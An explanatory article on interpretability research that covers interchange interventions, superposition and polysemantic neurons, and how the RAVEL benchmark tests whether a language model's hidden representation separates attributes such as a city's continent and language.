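# Entangled attributes in a shared hidden representation, and how interchange interventions test whether one can be isolated

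## Hidden vectors, attributes and interchange interventions

In an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, a researcher runs a neural network on one input, replaces some of its internal values with those another input produces, and checks whether the output changes as expected. The method is a standard tool of interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers often use it to find where a language model stores what it has learned about the things a text mentions.

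The city of Paris is an entity, and its attributes are properties with values, such as its continent (Europe), country (France) and language (French). When a language model reads "Paris", it produces a list of numbers at that point in the text, and its later answers about all three attributes can draw on the same list. Researchers have built several methods for finding the part of the list that carries a single attribute, and they test whether a method has succeeded by swapping that part between two inputs.

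### Tokens, layers and the hidden vector

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) study Meta's Llama2-7B in *RAVEL*, a benchmark for separating the attributes of entities. In this model, the name "Paris" ends in the token "is". The model holds a hidden vector for each token, which is a list of 4,096 numbers. The first version of this vector, the embedding, comes from a lookup table. Each of the model's 32 layers then computes a new version from the one before. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the prompt's final token into a probability for every token that could come next.

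A layer has two components. Attention gathers information from other tokens, while the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each token separately, transforms what is there and often supplies stored facts. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, both components add their output to the existing vector:

vector after layer ℓ = vector after layer ℓ − 1 + attention output + MLP output

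A token's hidden vector at any depth is its embedding plus everything the layers so far have added to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. Later layers take it as input, which makes it a natural place to intervene.

Models of this kind process text from left to right, so a token's vector can reflect only that token and earlier ones. The last token of an entity's name is therefore the first position where the whole name is available, and Huang and colleagues search only there. This is a convenient convention, but Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *HyperDAS* that for some entities the information is elsewhere, and they train a separate network to choose the position.

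### Reading a vector and changing it

An older way to look for an attribute is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes the hidden vector as input and predicts the attribute. If a probe can predict the continent of cities outside its training data, the vectors contain the continent in some extractable form, but the model may not use it. A vector can carry information by coincidence, and it is hard to distinguish what the model has learned from what the probe has learned.

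Two papers from 2020 went further and changed the vector. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, studied gender stereotypes in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "she" a probability of about 22.4% and "he" about 3.1%. With "man" in place of "nurse", the figures were 2.4% and 31.5%. The researchers then kept the sentence about the nurse but set chosen neurons (single numbers in the vector for "nurse") to the values they take for "man". Any resulting shift towards "he" must pass through those neurons. Changing a tiny fraction of the neurons, mostly in the embedding and the first layer, had the same effect as changing them all.

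Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) defined the interchange intervention under that name in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. They ran it alongside probes on Google's BERT, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. For example, "The children are not holding plants" implies that they are not holding flowers, but without "not", the sentence about flowers implies the one about plants. A short algorithm solves this task by determining the relation between the two words and reversing it if the sentence contains "not". An algorithm like this, with named variables, serves as a causal model, which is a hypothesis about what the network computes.

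Geiger and colleagues looked for where BERT stores the relation between the words. They considered 36 places, three tokens at each of twelve layers, and probes recovered the relation with high accuracy at 34 of them. They then picked one place and copied the hidden vector there from one example to another, for every pair among their 2,678 examples, or about seven million swaps. If BERT works like the algorithm, its answer should flip when the two examples have different word relations and stay the same when the relations match. This held for every pair within each of four groups of examples, the largest with 98 members. Random effects would almost never produce groups of that size, but the groups make up a small part of the data.

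The probes found the relation nearly everywhere, but a probe shows only that information is present. A successful swap shows that the model uses the information, and the swaps showed this for a few groups of examples at one place. A failed swap is weaker evidence, since BERT may store the relation in different places for different inputs. Geiger and colleagues also suspected that whole vectors were too coarse a unit to swap.

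Later work gives further evidence that a model may not use a property that a probe can find in its vectors. In 2021 Elazar and colleagues removed linguistic properties from a model's vectors and measured how much its performance fell. As *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises their result, a probe's accuracy does not correlate with how much a property matters to the task. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a recent example in two models that handle both text and images. Probes are informative in both models, but interventions have different effects. In Chameleon-7B, changing the vector along a single direction has a clear and selective effect. In BAGEL's understanding pathway, changing it along one direction or sixteen has no selective effect. The paper attributes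 this to the information being entangled with the model's general capacity.

### Directions, subspaces and the swap formula

If the whole vector is too coarse, the obvious alternative is to swap single numbers within it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how that can fail, using a network small enough to work through by hand. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its hidden vector has two numbers:

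hidden vector = x₁ · (0.94, 0.34) + x₂ · (−0.34, 0.94)

The two hidden numbers are the pair (x₁, x₂) rotated by 20 degrees. The network adds them, subtracts 1.8 and answers "true" if the result is above zero, which gives the right answer in all four cases.

An interchange intervention can test whether the network's first hidden number holds x₁. The researcher runs the network on a base input, replaces that number with its value from a source input, and observes the answer. Let the base be (0, 1), with hidden vector (−0.34, 0.94) and answer "false", and let the source be (1, 1), with hidden vector (0.60, 1.28). Changing only x₁ from 0 to 1 should turn the base's answer into "true". Copying the first hidden number gives (0.60, 0.94), whose sum is below 1.8, so the answer stays "false". Even so, the network may have a separate place for x₁.

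The place is a direction. A direction is a vector of length 1, here (0.94, 0.34), and a vector's coordinate along it comes from multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. For the base this gives −0.34 × 0.94 + 0.94 × 0.34 = 0, and for the source 0.60 × 0.94 + 1.28 × 0.34 ≈ 1. Those are exactly the two values of x₁. To swap along the direction, one adds the difference, 1, times (0.94, 0.34) to the base vector. The result is (0.60, 1.28), and the network answers "true". A second source, (1, 0), shows what goes wrong with the other swaps. The correct answer is "true" in every cell of this table, which gives the network's final sum and its answer:

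| Copied into the base (0, 1) | Source (1, 1) | Source (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden number only | −0.26, false | 0.08, true |
| Whole hidden vector | 0.08, true | −0.52, false |
| Part along (0.94, 0.34) | 0.08, true | 0.08, true |

Copying the whole vector from (1, 0) fails because x₂ = 0 comes along with x₁ = 1.

In a language model one direction may be too few, so researchers swap a subspace: all the vectors that a chosen set of directions can form in combination. Sun and colleagues settled on 128 directions for Llama3-8B, whose hidden vectors also have 4,096 numbers. The operation, equivalent to the one in *ReFT* (2024), a paper on adapting models by editing their hidden vectors, is

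h_new = h_base + RᵀR(h_source − h_base)

Here h_base and h_source are the hidden vectors, each with d numbers, that the model computes on the base and source prompts at the chosen layer and token. R is a matrix with r rows and d columns. Its rows are orthonormal directions, meaning that each has length 1 and any two are at right angles. Multiplying a vector by R gives its r coordinates along those directions. The transpose Rᵀ, which is R with rows and columns exchanged, turns the r coordinates back into a vector of d numbers. Together, the two steps, RᵀR, project a vector onto the subspace, keeping the part that lies within it and discarding the rest.

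The formula replaces the base vector's component in the subspace with the source vector's, and leaves the component orthogonal to the subspace unchanged. In the small network, R has the single row (0.94, 0.34). If R has as many rows as the vector has entries, RᵀR is the identity matrix, so h_new equals h_source and the operation swaps the whole vector.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) calls the full-vector swap a rather crude baseline because one hidden vector should carry many variables at once. Benchmarks still include it for comparison. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that it should fail on *RAVEL*, where the swap must leave the other attributes unchanged. Isolating one attribute then depends on the choice of R, which researchers usually learn from examples of swaps.

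### Paris and Tokyo

Huang and colleagues illustrate the test with two cities. The base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of", which the model normally completes with "Europe", and the source prompt is "Tokyo is a large city". The targeted attribute, which the subspace is supposed to carry, is the continent.

The experimenter first runs the model on the source prompt and saves the hidden vector at the last token of "Tokyo" at a chosen layer. The experimenter then runs the model on the base prompt up to the same layer, applies the formula at the last token of "Paris", and lets the remaining layers run as usual on the altered vector. The model's weights and the words of the prompt stay the same.

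Suppose the model now answers "Asia". Nothing else in the base run depends on Tokyo, so the copied values must have caused the change, and the later layers must have used them to produce a continent. The source prompt never mentions continents, so the model encoded information that determines Tokyo's continent just from reading the name.

An answer of "Europe" is harder to interpret. The subspace may not carry the continent, or the swap may come too late, at a layer after attention has passed Paris's continent on to later tokens. Experimenters therefore repeat the swap at many layers and with many pairs of cities, and count how often the answer changes.

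Even if the model consistently answers "Asia", the subspace may carry other attributes too, since swapping the full vector could produce the same answer. Huang and colleagues therefore apply the same swap to "People in Paris speak". The model should still answer "French", because the swap is meant to change only the continent. An answer of "Japanese" would mean that the swap also transferred the language.

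### Why the values come from another prompt

The Stanford AI Lab lists other ways to disturb a hidden vector, including zeros, random jitter and learned masks. It treats the interchange intervention as the special case in which the new values are ones the network produces on some actual input. Huang and colleagues prefer that case because most possible settings of a hidden vector never occur on any input, and a model's response to such a setting reveals little about how the model normally works. This problem applies to zeros too. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) observes that an activation of zero has no special meaning, and rates replacing activations with their average over a dataset as only slightly more principled.

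Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of corrupting a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" before restoring parts of the original computation. One adds strong random noise to the embeddings of the name, and the other replaces the name with a related one, "The Colosseum". In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a sharp peak of importance around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak under replacement. In a smaller GPT-2, noise made one attention head appear to harm a task that earlier work had shown it to help. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states outside its normal range and breaks its mechanisms, but they call their evidence tentative. On some arithmetic tasks, replacement gave the sharper peaks.

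Copied values are also useful for studying attributes because they let researchers predict a specific new answer. Zeros and noise can show that an answer breaks, but not which answer should replace it. With values copied from Tokyo, the model should answer "Asia", and the prediction is wrong if it doesn't.

Copying does not entirely remove the problem when the swap covers only part of a vector. Each part of the new vector comes from a natural vector, but the model might never produce that combination itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this for two dimensions in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the model's natural vectors fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc,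 about 1.41 from the centre. The same happens with almost any shape other than a box aligned with the swapped coordinates, and Grant and colleagues also measured such departures in real models. A departure is harmless to a claim about the output if the later layers respond as they would have without it. It undermines the claim if it activates pathways that are inactive on ordinary inputs, because the model can then give the predicted answer by a route it does not normally take.

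## Why one vector carries several attributes of the same entity

Training adjusts a model's weights to improve predictions of the next token, and many arrangements of the same information in the hidden vector serve that purpose equally well. The model therefore doesn't have to store each attribute in separate entries of the vector. Isolating an attribute would be easy if it did, for example with the continent of "Paris" in the first hundred entries and the language in the next hundred.

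### From distributed representations to superposition

In the 1980s, David Rumelhart, James McClelland, Paul Smolensky and others who modelled the mind with networks of simple units proposed that a network represents a concept as a pattern of activity across many units, and that each unit takes part in many patterns. One attraction was that similar things get similar patterns, so what a network learns about Paris partly carries over to Lyon. Interpretability researchers still start from this work. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites Smolensky to support the claim that the concepts a network computes with need not correspond to individual neurons.

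In a language model, "neuron" usually means one of the numbers in the middle of an MLP, not an entry of the hidden vector. Each MLP computes these numbers from the hidden vector (Llama2-7B has 11,008 per layer) and combines them into the output it adds to the residual stream.

The best-known neuron with several meanings is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described how it responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *what are polysemantic neurons*, an introduction on the LessWrong forum, explains why the researchers thought the two meanings were unrelated. If the neuron detected a shared quality such as sleekness, snakes and ferrets should activate it too, but in experiments only cats and cars did.

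*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) offers an explanation. It starts from the observation that some neurons match a recognisable feature of the input, but that this seems rare in large language models. A vector of m numbers has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. To represent more than m features, a model can use directions that are nearly at right angles, which causes some interference between them. This arrangement, called superposition, works well when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two features interfere only when both are present.

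Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze a list of features x into a shorter hidden vector and then recover it:

hidden vector = Wx

output = ReLU(Wᵀ · hidden vector + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction for one feature, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five sparse, equally important features and two hidden numbers, the directions end up 72 degrees apart around a circle.

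Suppose only the first feature is present, with value 1. Multiplying the hidden vector by the five directions gives 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. ReLU removes the negative values and a slightly negative b removes the 0.31s, leaving only the correct feature. Now suppose the first and third features are present together. Each gives only 0.19, while the absent feature between them gives 0.62, so the network outputs the wrong one. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a layman's account from 2023, describes the same failure with five concepts on two neurons, where "dog" and "heart" together might come out as "apple".

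Interference is much milder in a long vector. Two random directions of 4,096 numbers typically overlap by about 0.016, against 0.31 for neighbours in the five-feature example. Llama2-7B represents 32,000 tokens with vectors of 4,096 numbers, so some overlap is unavoidable. According to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*, Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore of MIT looked for this overlap in four families of open models. They found that the output layers represent every token with overlapping vectors, and that the overlap shrinks in proportion to 1/m as the width m grows. They measured vectors for tokens, though, and the attributes of a city could overlap more or less.

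A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. The AI Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other ways this can happen. Features can be perpendicular to each other without lining up with the neurons, the network can encode a feature non-linearly, or it can compute its answer without separate features. The small network that Geiger and colleagues worked through by hand is an example of the first. Each hidden number mixed the two inputs, but the inputs had perpendicular directions. To isolate an attribute in that case, it is enough to choose new perpendicular directions, but under superposition some overlap remains whichever perpendicular directions one chooses.

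### Facts gather before the question arrives

A model may put a city's language in its hidden vector for that city even when the prompt asks only for the continent. Superposition explains how the vector can hold both attributes, and the order of computation explains much of why the model puts both there. The model processes text from left to right, so the hidden vector at "Paris" is identical at every layer in "Paris is in the continent of" and "Paris is in the country of". Anything that later tokens take from that vector must already be in it or follow from something that is.

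Geva and colleagues traced this process in two open models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), using prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". They blocked attention between chosen tokens at chosen layers to see when the model failed to give the right answer. They also converted the hidden vector at the last token of the entity's name into a ranking of words, and counted how many of the top words were related to the entity.

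In their account, the early MLPs enrich the vector at the last token of the name with many facts about the entity, most of them irrelevant to the prompt. Attention meanwhile carries the relation ("is owned by") to the end of the prompt. In later layers, attention from that final token extracts the requested attribute from the entity's vector. The word counts, like a probe, show only what can be read from the vector, but the blocking experiments show that the model depends on this route.

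In "Paris is in the continent of", the vector at "Paris" would therefore hold the country, the language and many other attributes by the time the model uses it at the last token. The argument is weaker when the prompt names the attribute before the entity. In "The continent that contains Paris is", the vector at "Paris" can reflect the word "continent", so the model could in principle favour that attribute.

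### Four sources of entanglement

Attributes in the same vector may still be perfectly separable. When a swap meant to change only a city's continent also changes its language, the cause may be how the model stores or computes the attributes, how they correlate among real cities, or how the researcher chose the subspace.

Attributes can become entangled when a model stores them in directions that are not at right angles. Suppose that later layers compute the continent as the dot product of the hidden vector with (1, 0), where +1 means Europe and −1 means Asia. They compute the language as the dot product of the same vector with (0.5, 0.87), where +1 means French and −1 means Japanese. The two directions are 60 degrees apart. The vector for Paris is (1, 0.58), which gives +1 for both attributes, and the vector for Tokyo is (−1, −0.58), which gives −1 for both.

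| Copied from Tokyo into Paris | Continent | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +1 | +1 |
| Part along the continent direction | −1 | 0 |
| Part at right angles to the language direction | 0 | +1 |
| Whole vector | −1 | −1 |

Copying along the continent direction moves Paris to Asia but leaves its language halfway between French and Japanese. Copying at right angles to the language direction protects the language but moves the continent only halfway. In this example, no swap with perpendicular directions can change the continent fully and keep the language intact. A different kind of map could. It takes the two attribute values themselves as coordinates, replaces the continent value and converts back, which gives the vector (−1, 1.73). That vector is much longer than either city's, so it may again be a state the model never produces. Huang and colleagues allow any invertible map in their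 definition of a feature, but all the methods they compare use perpendicular directions except the sparse autoencoder, a type of network covered in a later section. The overlap is therefore a property of the model, but how much it disturbs other attributes also depends on the kind of swap.

Attributes of the same entity are often correlated in the data. A city's timezone helps predict its country but doesn't determine it, since Tokyo and Seoul are both nine hours ahead of Greenwich. Huang and colleagues chose city attributes with such relations in mind, and they rate latitude and longitude as the least correlated of the pairs they discuss, even though the answers to both take the same form. Because timezone and country often change together, a model trained on text about real cities might use partly the same directions for both, which would entangle them in its representation. If the model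 keeps them separate, the correlation is still a problem for the researcher, because most pairs of cities that differ in timezone also differ in country.

Entailment is a stricter link between attributes. A city's country determines its continent, with a few exceptions such as Russia and Turkey, which lie on two, but its continent doesn't determine its country. This too is a fact about the world and doesn't depend on the model. If a swap is meant to change only the country of Paris and the source is Tokyo, the model should place Paris in Japan but still in Europe, though no city is in both. If the source is Madrid, there is no conflict, because Spain is also in Europe. A model that stores country and continent separately can pass the Tokyo test by giving contradictory answers, while a model that keeps its answers consistent fails. Huang and colleagues accept that for some pairs there may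 be no feature that always changes one attribute without ever changing the other. They regard evidence of this as an insight into how the model structures its knowledge.

The model can also derive one attribute from another. If the vector at "Paris" holds the country and a later layer works out the continent from it, then replacing France with Japan changes the continent too, even if the country has its own perpendicular direction. Arora and colleagues found such a derivation in questions that lead from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, where small sets of neurons perform the step from city to state. This kind of entanglement arises from the model's computation rather than its storage, so its effects should differ from those of overlapping directions. Changing the country affects the continent but not the reverse, whereas overlapping directions disturb each other both ways.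 The effect should also disappear if the swap comes after the layer that derives the continent.

A method can also make attributes look entangled when the model stores them separately. Suppose a model stores the continent in the first of two numbers and the language in the second, so that Paris is (1, 1) and Tokyo is (−1, −1). A researcher trains a direction on this pair of cities and checks only the continent. Training may equally find (1, 0) or (0.71, 0.71), because copying Tokyo's value into Paris along either direction changes the continent from +1 to −1. Copying along the second direction also changes French to Japanese. This spurious entanglement arises because both attributes differ between the two training cities. Using Montréal as a source city would expose the mistake, because it is French-speaking but on another continent.

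### The 2026 dispute over single neurons

One argument for searching among directions was that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. Evidence against that claim grew during 2026. In January, Arora and colleagues reported that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. In October, Cammarata went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that he and others had misread the original evidence for superposition.

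Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, re-examined the neuron for cats and cars and concluded that it detects V shapes. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that pool-table corners and the noses of bullet trains also activate it, and that round shapes inhibit it. This contradicts the older claim that only cats and cars activate the neuron. A revision of 30 October clarified that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that they share the V shape.

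Cammarata's evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two "poles" and estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing to gradual growth in what a neuron detects. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

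The 90% figure is imprecise, as the essay acknowledges, because it depends on how weak an activation has to be before the audit ignores it and on what counts as one thing. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on the essay, also warns against comparing it with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's project at OpenAI found interpretable in 2023. A closer comparison uses the same model, GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons, although the tools have also changed since 2023.

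In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed with a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on another Qwen model. They traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped its activity into modes by these connections. Most neurons had a single mode, or one whose effects far outweighed the rest, but some were "genuinely polysemantic". Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, so its predictions depend mostly on the strong activations. Plain-language descriptions of neurons could be used to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text.

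Later that month, Shone and Dunlap (2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, reported a different measurement in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the output, and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, but the same neuron can still serve unrelated purposes on different occasions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, one neuron adds the token "John" both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in one about who wrote the fourth Gospel.

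According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic. Hindustan Times reports that Nanda also worries that neurons may do something in combination that can't be seen in any one of them alone. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider et al., 2026) provides evidence that neurons still serve more than one concept. Masking a whole neuron to remove one concept harmed other concepts substantially more than intervening only on a range of its activation. A neuron may therefore appear to have a single meaning at high activation and still matter to other concepts at lower values.

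The measurements are strong evidence against the view that neurons in current language models are mostly arbitrary mixtures. They do not show how many meanings a typical neuron has, because that depends on how broadly one defines a single meaning.

### From a clean neuron to a whole attribute

Cammarata's generous definition of a neuron with one main job is a serious limitation when the goal is to isolate attributes. A neuron that fires for anything to do with France meets the definition, since French food, the French language and Paris are all related. But testing isolation means checking whether France's continent can be changed without changing its language. A France neuron that meets the definition could carry both attributes, and changing its activation would then affect both.

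An attribute such as "country" is also a variable with many possible values. To isolate it, a swap must be able to replace any country with any other. Turning up a neuron for Japan is not enough, because that does not turn off whatever encodes France. One neuron usually doesn't hold even a single fact. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

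Attributes can also become entangled in the step from the MLP to the residual stream, where the swaps usually take place. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as adding its activation times one fixed vector to the stream. A clean Europe neuron and a clean French neuron each add their own vector, and these two vectors need not be at right angles. If they overlap, the later layers face the 60-degree problem above, however clean the neurons were. The neuron for "John" also makes the same contribution to two unrelated facts, so changing it to alter the Gospel's author could also alter the name of the password cracker.

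Some properties need more than one neuron or direction to represent them. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes research that found the months of the year arranged in a loop within the hidden vectors, and years along a smooth curve. Suppose January sits at (1, 0) on a circle and April at (0, 1). Copying only the first number from April into January gives (0, 0), the centre of the circle, which does not correspond to any month. The swap has to include both directions to turn January into April.

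## Test pairs whose correct answer depends on the targeted attribute

To judge a swap, researchers have to know in advance which answer it should produce. This is easy to work out by hand for Paris and Tokyo, but for thousands of pairs and several attributes, they take the expected answers from a causal model. They make the swap in the causal model's named variables, make the corresponding swap in the network, and compare the two outputs.

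### The same swap in an algorithm and in a network

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain the method using a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y, stores the sum in one place, and then adds z. The causal model is this algorithm, with a variable S for x + y.

Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3), which gives 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 6), which gives 15. In the causal model, S is 3 on the base and 9 on the source, so using the source's S in the base run gives 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher copies the source's hidden vector into the base run at the place that supposedly holds S. An output of 12 supports the hypothesis. An output of 6 would suggest that the place has no influence, and an output of 15 would suggest that it also carries z.

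An output of 9 would suggest that the place carries only one of the first two numbers, but it wouldn't show which one, because 4 + 2 + 3 and 1 + 5 + 3 both equal 9. With the source (4, 7, 6), the output would be 9 if the place holds only x, 11 if it holds only y, and 14 if it holds their sum. What we can learn from a swap therefore depends on the pair of inputs as well as on the place.

If the outputs agree for every pair of inputs and every variable, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network. This is too much to expect of a network trained on a hard task. The main test case in the 2021 paper was a BERT model that judged whether one sentence follows from another when both contain words such as "every" and "no". It was right on 88.5% of test examples. Geiger and colleagues took 1,000 examples, ran the swap on all one million ordered pairs, and looked for the largest group of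 examples in which every pair agreed with the causal model. BERT had a sizeable group for almost every variable they tested, while an older type of network with 46% accuracy had much smaller ones.

They also required each group to contain at least one "impactful" pair, in which the swap should change the answer. Without this condition, a location with no influence on the answer could pass the test on a group where the causal model predicts no change for every pair.

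*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses a simpler measure, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which has since become standard:

IIA = swaps after which the network and the causal model give the same output ÷ all swaps

The paper illustrates interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) with a small network that takes two true-or-false inputs and answers correctly in all four cases. The causal model has two variables, and each can be tested with 4 × 4 = 16 ordered pairs of base and source, which makes 32 swaps in total. The network gives the wrong output after 6 of them, so its IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%. It therefore does not quite work like the causal model, even though it answers every input correctly. In 2023 Geiger and colleagues extended the measure to swaps of a subspace.

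IIA is an average over test pairs, so it depends on which pairs are included. An IIA of 80% could be a strong result, or it could be the same score that a swap with no effect would get on those pairs.

### Entities, prompts and splits in *RAVEL*

Huang and colleagues built *RAVEL* so that the same pair of entities can serve as a test for several attributes. It covers five types of entity, and every entity has a value for every attribute of its type:

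| Entity type | Entities | Prompt templates | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | 150 | Country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, timezone |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | 100 | Field, award year, birth year, country of birth, gender |
| Verb | 986 | 60 | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular |
| Physical object | 563 | 60 | Category, colour, size, texture |
| Occupation | 799 | 50 | Duty, gender bias, industry, work location |

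The attributes differ in how many values they can take. Texture has two, continent has six, and each of the 986 verbs has its own past tense.

An attribute prompt names an entity and has the model supply one of its attributes. Some attribute prompts are unfinished sentences, such as "Paris is in the continent of", while others imitate a data file with a field for the model to fill in. Many begin with a solved example, such as "Toronto is in Canada." An entity prompt is a sentence from Wikipedia that mentions the entity but doesn't require the model to supply any of the attributes. The base is always an attribute prompt, because the researcher has to be able to check the model's answer. The source can be either kind.

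The dataset comes with two splits, each with 50% of the material for training, 25% for development and 25% for testing. In the Entity split, the test set uses the same templates as the training set but new entities, while in the Context split it uses the same entities but new templates.

The difference matters because a method can do well on familiar entities by recognising them individually. Huang and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama2-7B's vectors at layer 7. The probes identified Nobel laureates' birth years with 100% accuracy under the Context split, but only 1% under the Entity split. For gender, the figures were 100% and 93%. Evidently, the probes had learned something general about gender, but for birth years they had mostly learned to recognise individual laureates.

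A swap is hard to interpret if the model gets the underlying facts wrong. If Llama2-7B placed Tokyo in Africa, an answer of "Africa" would count as a failure even if the swap had transferred the continent perfectly. Huang and colleagues therefore kept only the entities and templates on which the model was most accurate. This left 2,800 entities, including 800 cities, and accuracy on the remaining prompts ranges from 94.3% for laureates and objects to 97.1% for cities. For latitude and longitude, they accept any answer within two degrees. Because of this filter, the results apply to facts the model recalls reliably. Facts it recalls less reliably could be represented differently.

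### The label rule

Each test example consists of a base prompt, a source prompt, a targeted attribute and an expected answer. If the base prompt asks about the targeted attribute, the expected answer is the source entity's value. If it asks about any other attribute, the expected answer is the base entity's own value. With Tokyo as the source, the rule gives these answers:

| Base prompt | Continent targeted | Country targeted | Language targeted |
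|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in the continent of" | Asia | Europe | Europe |
| "Paris is in the country of" | France | Japan | France |
| "People in Paris speak" | French | French | Japanese |

Only the targeted attribute differs across each row. A swap that transfers everything gives "Asia" in all three cells of the first row, which is wrong in two of them.

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), reuses some of the city data and specifies the causal model behind this rule. The causal model has one variable for each attribute of the city and another for which attribute the prompt asks about. It outputs the value of the requested attribute, so replacing the continent variable changes the output only when the prompt asks for the continent.

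*RAVEL* has three scores for a subspace that targets a given attribute:

- Cause is the share of prompts about the targeted attribute that the model answers with the source entity's value.
- Isolation is the share of prompts about another attribute that the model still answers with the base entity's value. Huang and colleagues calculate it for each untargeted attribute and take the average.
- Disentangle = (Cause + Isolation) / 2

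A method's score for an entity type is its average Disentangle score over the attributes, and its overall score is the average over the five types.

Since Isolation is an average, it can hide a complete failure to separate two attributes. Suppose swapping the country subspace always changes both a city's country and its language, but never the other four attributes. The subspace's Cause score is 100%, its Isolation score is 4/5, or 80%, and its Disentangle score is 90%. Huang and colleagues also report how often each swap changes each attribute, and a reader needs those figures to notice the problem.

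### What useless swaps score

A perfect full-vector swap makes the model treat Paris as Tokyo in every respect. It always changes the targeted attribute and never preserves the others, so its Cause score is 1, its Isolation score is 0 and its Disentangle score is 0.5. With no swap, the Cause score is 0 and the Isolation score is 1, which again gives 0.5. Neither isolates the targeted attribute, so a method has to score above 0.5 to improve on them.

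Giving equal weight to Cause and Isolation puts the two on the same level. In the table above, the answers without any swap are correct in six of the nine cells. With all six city attributes, they would be correct in 30 of 36 cells, so a plain average over the cells would give 83% without any swap.

Some measured results are close to those of a swap that changes nothing. Differential binary masking, a method that learns which individual entries of the vector to swap, scored 98.6% for Isolation and 0.3% for Cause on laureates' birth years under the Entity split. Its Disentangle score was therefore about 49.5%, although the swap almost never changed a birth year. On the size of objects, it scored 98.0% for Isolation and 2.0% for Cause, giving a Disentangle score of exactly 50%.

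The full-vector swap scored less than that in *RAVEL*, with 40.5% under the Entity split and 39.5% under the Context split. *RAVEL* doesn't explain the gap of about ten points, but the definitions of the scores narrow the possible causes. A full-vector swap is the same operation whichever attribute the test targets. Averaged over all attributes, its Cause score is therefore the share of answers that match the source entity, and its Isolation score is the share that match the base entity. If every answer matched exactly one of the two, these shares would add up to 100%, and their average, the Disentangle score, would be 50%. A score of 40.5% means that they add up to 81%, so roughly 19% of answers matched neither entity. If some pairs have the same value for an attribute, the share that matched neither is higher, because an answer that matches both entities counts twice.

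The model's ordinary errors explain part of this, since it gets about 5% of the retained prompts wrong even without a swap. Much of the rest probably comes from runs that mix two entities. The swap replaces the vector at the last token of the name, at layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for the other types. Any earlier tokens of the name still belong to the base entity, and attention may already have passed some of the base entity's attributes to later tokens. The remaining layers then receive information about both entities and can produce an answer that fits neither.

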